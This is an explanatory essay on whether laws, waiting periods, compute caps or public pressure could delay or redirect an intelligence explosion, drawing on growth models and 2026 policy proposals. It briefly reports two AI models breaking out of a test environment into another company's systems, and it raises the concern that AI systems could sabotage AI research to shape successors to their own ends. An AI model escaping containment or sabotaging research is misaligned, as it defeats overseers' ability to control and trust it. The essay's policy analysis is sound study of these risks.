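# Can regulation or social action delay or redirect the technological singularity, and what would need to be known first?

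## What it would mean to delay or redirect the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier ways of predicting events fail. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) brings it about when machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation produces a more capable one, sooner than the last did. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this could happen. Whether laws, international agreements or public pressure could change it is a separate question, complicated by the several meanings of "stopping the singularity". The phrase may refer to forbidding it altogether, delaying it, making it more gradual, or changing its outcome. A measure that does one of these may not help with the others.

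### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the central argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon lag far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some later quotations omit. Good did not want to delay the machine. He wrote that the survival of humanity "depends on the early construction" of it, as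 quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later supplied the name. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by rehearsing possibilities in their heads. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to open a similar gap, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Nearly all of the present debate concerns AI, but rules for AI laboratories would not restrict the biological route.

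In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in steps, so that a critic has to say which one fails. The steps are that there will be human-level AI before long, that if so, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that if so, AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than Vinge. So even if every step holds, Good's reasoning doesn't establish when the singularity would happen or how fast.

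The last step assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% improvement instead leads to only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the series levels off at a system about 21% better than the one at the start. Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", in which human-level machines double their processing speed with every two years of work they do. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and (physical limits aside) an endless number of doublings would fit into four years. Both processes are feedback loops, so a feedback loop can exist without progress running away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the dividing line at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability yields enough extra productivity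 to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. On this view, a whole research system crosses the line, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence.

The singularity is worth distinguishing from an intelligence explosion, although writers, including Chalmers, often use the two terms interchangeably. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. That rate of progress could in principle be measured. The singularity is the larger upheaval that may follow, once systems far beyond human ability are driving progress in general. In most of the current literature, an intelligence explosion is the route to the singularity, and it is the part of the process that a rule could most directly affect.

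### Recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree

The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI contributes to AI research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. The loop can include people, chips and data, and need not be a single machine rewriting itself.

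There is therefore a spectrum, and *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes the company's movement along it. By the company's account, people wrote all the code by hand until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, "coding agents", programs that carry out tasks with some independence, wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. At the far end is a stage Anthropic calls "closing the loop", where AI systems design and train their successors. Anthropic says that it has not reached this stage and that reaching it is not inevitable for anyone.

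Another way to mark positions on the spectrum is by who checks the improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers this way. In some systems a person reviews each change. In others an automatic test scores the changes while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the published work belongs to the middle group. Chen and colleagues also separate bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external standard, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it may change the standard too. A model that corrects a mistake in its draft is doing something much more limited than an agent that revises the criteria for judging its next version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is limited because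 the most advanced work happens inside companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish.

Recursive self-improvement may not begin on a single day, which is awkward for regulators because they will have to draw any legal line partway through a gradual process. But a gradual process also offers more places to intervene than a sudden one would.

### Preventing, delaying, slowing and redirecting

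In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an intelligence explosion would start in January 2029 without any new policy. It would run through four generations of models, each taking three months to build the next, and deliver six years' worth of progress by the end of the year. A policy might change whether this happens, when it starts, how fast it runs, or what kind of systems and institutions result.

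To prevent the explosion, governments would have to impose and permanently enforce something like a worldwide ban on AI systems that can automate AI research. Vinge thought this was hopeless because competition would always defeat it.

Delay is a more modest goal. If every developer stopped work on frontier models, the most capable in existence, for one year, the explosion would start in January 2030 instead of a year earlier. If nothing else changed, it would still compress six years of progress into twelve months. Society would gain a year to prepare, but no extra time once the explosion was under way.

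Slowing lengthens the interval between generations of models without changing the starting date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a waiting period: companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the imaginary case, each generation would then take about twelve months instead of three, and the same six years of progress would take roughly four years, provided that people and older models could not make up for the delay.

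Starting the process earlier can even make it slower. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider bringing the start forward to stretch the process out and lower the peak rate of change. The peak matters to them because technology can accelerate while people and institutions mostly cannot. They ask the reader to imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy would have more time if events unfolded more slowly, but not if the compressed decade merely began a year later.

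Redirecting the singularity would mean changing its outcome but not its timing. An intelligence explosion might still begin in January 2029 and last a year, but governments would have used the time before it to fund alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes and grants of compute (the hardware, and time on it, that AI work requires) as ways to do this. Governments might also have ensured that data centres and chip production were spread across several democracies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse propose, so that no single company or state controls the result. Vinge thought the singularity could not be prevented, but he believed people could influence it. He wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with small things and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", though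 it may not be clear which small change is the right one.

Few real measures will fit only one of these descriptions. The waiting period, for instance, mainly slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues also value it because it postpones when AI systems could sabotage AI research and shape the next model to their own ends. This affects the course of events as much as their pace. "Pacing", a term that became common in 2026, covers both delay and slowing. It means choosing how fast frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily halting them.

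### Choosing not to go on

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each step of his argument. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, by which Chalmers means that those who could continue might choose not to. People may lose the inclination as the singularity approaches. Governments may use legal, financial or military means to prevent the work. Advanced AI systems may decline to build successors, either because their designers gave them that disposition or because they conclude that a successor would not be in their interests.

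Regulation is therefore one of the classical argument's stated exceptions. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but added that it was far from obvious that there would be any defeaters, or that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. His doubt about indefinite prevention is a much weaker objection to a two-year delay, which only requires the motive to last two years.

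Chalmers considers the reply that one advanced system might be enough to start a singularity, whatever everyone else prefers, if it greatly values creating still more advanced systems. He grants that this may well be right if such a system comes first, but if it arrives later, other systems of similar ability may be able to restrain it. The order in which systems appear would then matter as well as the date, which is a reason to treat redirection as more than a fallback in case delay fails.

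None of this matters if an intelligence explosion is impossible, and opinion on that was divided. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his article. He counted about four that wholeheartedly predicted a singularity and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected the idea, with most of the others leaning in favour. The firm sceptics mostly doubted that machines could get that far.

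### Why the question became practical in 2026

For decades, delaying or redirecting the singularity was largely a subject for philosophers and novelists. By September 2026, AI systems were producing most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues, which had not been true even a year earlier. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief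 scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The letter asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that it had 1,224 signatories and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. He also quotes a rough count that about 4% of all staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and nearly 10% at Anthropic, so the letter is better evidence about prominent researchers than about the workforce. In the same piece, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the laboratories, complained that the letter played down the danger of extinction. The request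 for tools is some evidence that they do not yet exist, but it does not show that they would work.

Regulation or social action can delay an intelligence explosion only if somebody knows what sets its speed, because restricting an unimportant input will not slow it. Restricting an important input may delay it by months or years, but rivals who keep going may cancel the delay. If those rivals can be bound, some authority has to bind them and check that they comply. If they cannot, it might still be possible to change how the singularity unfolds without changing when it happens. Each of these steps requires knowledge that regulators may not have in time. Some people therefore recommend that governments wait until they have observed early self-improving systems, which is sound only if observers can learn from those systems how later ones will behave and can measure how close the explosion is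 before it begins.

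## What sets the speed of an intelligence explosion

The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how much each generation of AI systems helps to build the next and how long each generation takes. Better chips and better software could both contribute, but chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can deploy improved software almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software-driven explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly constant and all the acceleration comes from software.

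In the software version of the feedback loop, a company expands its research workforce by running many copies of a model that can do some of its researchers' work. The larger workforce finds software improvements sooner, such as a way to train a model with less compute. The same chips can then train a more capable model or run more copies of the current one, and the workforce grows again.

The workforce of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies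 now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's systems do. We also can't tell from the number of researchers how much faster research would go, because 20 million of them might duplicate each other's work or run out of easy discoveries.

### A model of the feedback loop

To estimate the speed-up, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

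dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. E is effective research labour, the total research work that people and AI systems do. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how discovery responds to extra labour. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the rate of discovery, and if λ is lower, doubling the workforce less than doubles it. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder discovery becomes as software improves. If β is 0, a fixed workforce can improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks, because earlier researchers have already found the easier ideas.

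After full automation, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on how much compute the company gives them. Substituting kA for E gives a percentage growth rate of k^λ × A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

Chan and colleagues express the comparison as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress slows. If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

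In their worked example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Software improvements now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, so the doublings after full automation would take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, and so on. After nine of them, about 17 months in all, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

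If the doublings continued without limit, A would become infinite in about 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect this, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that models of this type mostly describe growth in the amount of AI labour and leave out the possibility that later systems have better ideas than any number of earlier ones could.

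### How large r is, and whether it would last

The values in the worked example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The paper compares the growth of software efficiency with the number of published papers in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so the data for those fields are compatible with both an explosion and progress that fades.

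The number of papers published is a poor measure of research effort. The residual connection, an important design feature of language models, came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind it. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency improved about threefold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is just under 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and get roughly 1.

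Even these figures may make an explosion look too likely, because they describe a period in which compute was growing quickly. In a software-driven explosion, only research labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r should be cut to a third of its estimated value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Some software improvements may also have been useful only because companies had more compute. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs and much smaller ones in small runs. A freeze on compute might therefore lower r as well as stopping the growth of one input.

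Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use. They also treat a gain in ability as equivalent to adding more researchers, although one exceptional researcher may achieve things that many mediocre ones cannot. And if academic research has grown more slowly than corporate research, counting it would raise r. Whatever the true value of r, the underlying equation was built for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, so applying it to a workforce that multiplies within months is a long extrapolation.

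In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last long enough to matter. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they would then improve by several orders of magnitude. Research usually gets harder. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad also cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and later projections had the population levelling off at about 11 billion.

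The semiconductor example shows that ideas get harder to find, which β already allows for, but not that a workforce that grows with every discovery would fail to keep up. The population example is more damaging, because an estimate of r from past data cannot show that r would stay above 1 through nine doublings, a 500-fold improvement in software. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, likewise warns that gains over a few generations need not turn into sustained acceleration. But Thorstad is arguing against a stronger claim than an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. Growth could stop well before machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice, and still compress several years of progress into one.

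Thorstad further argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But that result depends largely on the choice of scale. Ord explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Thorstad invites opponents to produce a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. A prominent example now is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks. Chan and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. Ord cautions that even an infinite score on this measure would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test.

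If Thorstad is right, a government that halts AI research to prevent an explosion gives up the benefits of that research for protection it probably didn't need. This favors restrictions that take effect only once there is evidence of acceleration. It is a weaker reason to prepare no restrictions at all, because the intervals for r are wide enough that Thorstad could well be wrong.

### What a policy can change in the model

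No law can change β, because the difficulty of the next discovery depends on the subject being researched. A government can influence when full automation arrives, and it can influence k by limiting how much compute a company uses to run automated researchers.

Chan and colleagues do not calculate the effect of such a limit, but their equation can be used to illustrate it roughly. Suppose a rule halves k on the day AI research becomes fully automated. The growth rate is proportional to k^λ, so it falls to 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38 of what it would have been. The first doubling of software quality then takes about 12 months instead of 4.5, and all nine doublings take about 45 months instead of 17. After the nine doublings, progress is ten times as fast as its reduced starting pace. Reaching ten times today's pace takes roughly another three months.

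The rule in this illustration delays the explosion by more than two years, but the explosion still happens, because r does not depend on k. The length of the delay depends on λ, and 1.40 is a high value. It implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles the rate of discovery, whereas economists usually assume λ is at most 1. With λ at 1 and the same rate of acceleration, halving k would lengthen 17 months to about 34.

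A single cut has less effect over time because each chip does more research as the software improves. To keep progress at a constant pace in the worked example, regulators would have to reduce k by about 18% every time software quality doubled. If they instead limited E, the total amount of effective research, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before, and there would be no explosion. But regulators can count chips much more easily than they can measure how much research each chip does.

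### Compute for experiments

The calculation above leaves out the compute needed to test research ideas. An automated workforce might need fewer experiments because it designs them more carefully, or it might produce thousands of promising ideas and have to wait for enough chips to test them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how readily a firm replaces one input with another when their relative prices change. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and scarce compute caps useful research effort no matter how much labour is available.

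*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of that shift gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labor are strong substitutes. In that case, an explosion requires only an r above 1, as in the simpler model.

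But as frontier models grow, realistic tests of new ideas may have to grow too. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier size. In this version, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments, so an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient software does not remove the obstacle on its own, because it benefits experiments and frontier training runs in equal proportion.

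The data are not good enough to show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in the same year OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant for a decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. In one check, Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and the figure fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which indicates complements.

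Even if compute and labour are complements, the ceiling on the speed of software progress may be high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses a common formula in which they are mild complements. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, so a decade of progress at today's pace would take about four months.

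Restricting compute would slow an explosion without preventing it if labour can replace experiments, but if it cannot, freezing the compute available for experiments could stop the acceleration altogether. A law that limited the size of final training runs but left research compute alone could backfire if progress depends on near-frontier experiments. Those experiments would be smaller, so companies could run more of them with the same chips.

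Public opposition already affects the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local resistance in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. But a software-driven explosion would run mostly on chips that companies already have, so blocking new data centres would slow it only if progress also depends on a growing supply of compute.

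A shortage of data could also slow an intelligence explosion, since the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Models increasingly learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Many results in AI research can also be checked this way, while biology often needs slow and costly laboratory work. An explosion might therefore advance much faster in software than in medicine.

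### Tasks that resist automation

The growth equation begins with full automation, but people still do part of the work, which creates a bottleneck. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this limit into a model of AI research. Efficiency gains let the same compute do more of the tasks AI can already perform. Capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, efficiency gains alone leave overall progress limited by the human share. An explosion therefore depends on how fast that share shrinks, and Chan and colleagues find no good data on which tasks will remain.

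Before full automation, progress may come in what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster. If the code already uses a chip at 50% of its potential, speeding it up can at most double its efficiency, and progress then stalls unless AI can help with something else. A regulator who saw only the spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion. The regulator could also mistake the later stall for a lasting limit, when it would end once AI learned to do the remaining tasks.

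Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the present loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that progress would accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that each one-point gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. They estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from AI and on the gain of about 16 points in the company's models since early 2025. The engineers probably overestimated the speed-up, so the true figure may be lower, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. On this evidence, the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026 but could become so without a sudden breakthrough.

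A government could deliberately preserve a human bottleneck, for instance by requiring a person to approve each major change to a new model. Such a rule would add little delay while people still do most of the research. As the automated work became faster, the approvals would take up a larger share of the total time.

### Processes that take time

A frontier training run can take three months or more, but in the worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. Both can be true only if a single run produces several doublings, or if companies find ways to improve models without training new ones. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model and training more efficiently, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

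Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines what kind of explosion is possible. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps. If each step must take at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can occur before any given date, so progress cannot become infinite by then, however much each step adds.

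An intelligence explosion could still be extremely fast. In the sequence Ord finds plausible, growth first accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a steady percentage rate far above the human one, then levels off as possible improvements run out. A legally required waiting period would raise that minimum and, unlike a fixed limit on chips, would remain effective as software improved. Ord also suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

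*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) extends the case that slow experiments limit progress. Luuk simulated researchers who choose hypotheses and test them. A more intelligent researcher chooses better, but each test takes the same time whoever runs it, so the ratio between two researchers' abilities limits how much faster one can be than the other. A perfect chooser can be at most ten times as fast as one who picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

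These limits follow from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis, but a cleverer researcher might also invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that superintelligent systems could develop new materials or medicines overnight than to doubt that they could rapidly improve their own software. Luuk concludes that governments should focus more on what AI systems are allowed to do and know than on how intelligent they are.

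The simulation also gives some support for mandatory delays. In the digital version, a highly intelligent researcher finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When Luuk added ten steps that required lengthy authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. The more intelligent researcher wasted little time on bad hypotheses, so the authorisations took up a larger share of its time. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect a human laboratory, but it could make up most of the time an automated laboratory needs for a year's work.

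## Rules that would slow AI development, and how much time each would buy

Most proposals for slowing AI development would limit how much compute a company uses for research, how capable the AI systems doing that research may be, or how quickly one generation of models can follow another. Others would halt a company's development until it meets a safety standard. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts that politicians will soon want to slow AI development. Leicht warns that if nobody has worked out a careful way to do it by then, politicians will do something crude, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

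### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a legal waiting period before companies could use a new frontier model for AI research. The wait, one of five principles for frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei wanted to draw a line within the spectrum of recursive self-improvement, between routine uses of AI, such as writing code that filters data, and fully autonomous development, which he considers dangerous for any company.

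As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the gap between the two figures to investors' pressure on AI companies to keep releasing competitive models. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was unimpressed and compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

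The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the nine-month waiting period described earlier, has a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used it to estimate how long each waiting period would delay two milestones. The first is an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research. The second is a system that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model for a third milestone, superintelligence.

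| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

These delays are shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice the modelled delay to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait because the company can work with the best model it is already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might give "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Gould and Bostock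 conclude that the proposed wait would give far less time than that.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, so the true delays could be much shorter or longer. Lifland assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and calls this assumption generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as significant. Gould and Bostock's results are not an independent check on Lifland's, because both come from the same group's modelling.

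A company could also get around the rule by putting a new model to work on safety research that happens to improve capabilities, or by selling the model to outsiders at once. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, therefore distinguish a wait that binds only the developer from one that also applies to its customers. If only the developer had to wait, a rival laboratory could buy access to the newest model and use it for AI research in the meantime.

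### Why the same wait matters more as progress speeds up

A fixed wait has more effect when AI is improving faster. In the growth model's worked example, software quality at first doubles every 4.5 months. With a two-month wait, the best model a company could use for research would then be about three-quarters as good as its newest. By the end, software quality doubles about every two weeks. At that pace, a two-month-old model would be four doublings behind, or one-sixteenth as good as the newest. But the wait would make it hard for progress to become that fast, because the automated researchers would be too far out of date.

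If all research stopped during the wait and each doubling required one new model, the nine doublings in the example would take about 35 months instead of 17. The first would take 6.5 months instead of 4.5, and the ninth would take two and a half months instead of two weeks. This is a rough upper limit because older models would continue the research during the wait, but the AI Futures estimates follow the same pattern. The delay to full automation is about as long as a single wait, and the delays to the later milestones are longer.

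AI currently does only part of the research. METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. Withholding the newest model for two weeks removes only a small part of that help, because the previous model provides most of it.

Companies could partly offset a waiting period by making each generation a bigger improvement. Ord distinguishes the generation time from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Quadrupling software quality every six months, for example, is as fast as doubling it every three. A waiting period sets a minimum for the generation time but not for the doubling time, so growth could still accelerate if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the one before.

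A second way to compensate is to improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Ord notes that this can take seconds, while better methods of pretraining (the long first stage of training) take months and a successor to today's chip-making machines would take decades. A rule that covered only newly trained models would miss these improvements. But Ord thinks they would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same, so this loophole is probably less serious than the one for small improvements to the model.

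The main weakness of Amodei's proposal may be that the wait is too short. Lifland supports the idea but recommends a longer period. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months. A wait has more effect when progress is faster, so an agency with the power to lengthen it could begin with a short one, provided it noticed the acceleration in time.

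### Delaying a training run

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

Lifland estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he suspects the model's figure is slightly too low. The delay is so short because researchers can keep testing ideas during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. To postpone dangerous capabilities by the full six weeks, a company would have to halt its experiments as well.

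The case for such a delay depends on how the company uses the time. According to Amodei, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This may have reduced the risk from the next model even if it arrives almost on schedule. The number of fixes alone doesn't show by how much, since it counts trivial and serious faults alike.

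### Caps on research compute

A research compute cap limits how much computing a company may spend on making its models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit of 15% of a company's compute. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. A 15% cap would cut that company's capability research compute by more than three-quarters, and the company could use the freed compute to serve customers or study safety.

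On these estimates, the cap would cause several times as much delay as a 60-to-90-day wait. It would limit how many automated researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can perform. The length of the delay depends on whether plentiful AI labour can replace experiments, which is unsettled. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come only from compute spent on experiments. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. But the assumption also rules out a software-driven explosion, so the result can't show how well a cap would restrain one.

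A percentage cap loosens as a company buys more chips. If its number of chips triples, 15% of the new total equals 45% of the old one. Westover's version would instead fix the limit at 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, or at zero. Even a fixed limit loosens as software improves, so *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) suggests compute limits that become stricter over time.

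Companies could evade a cap by hiding compute or by labelling capability research as something else. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log and classify every computing job, and that an independent auditor verify the totals. They would count as capability research any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they cannot define the category precisely. Serving customers can also contribute to research if the company trains later models on the conversations, and Larsen and Dean's example lists that portion separately.

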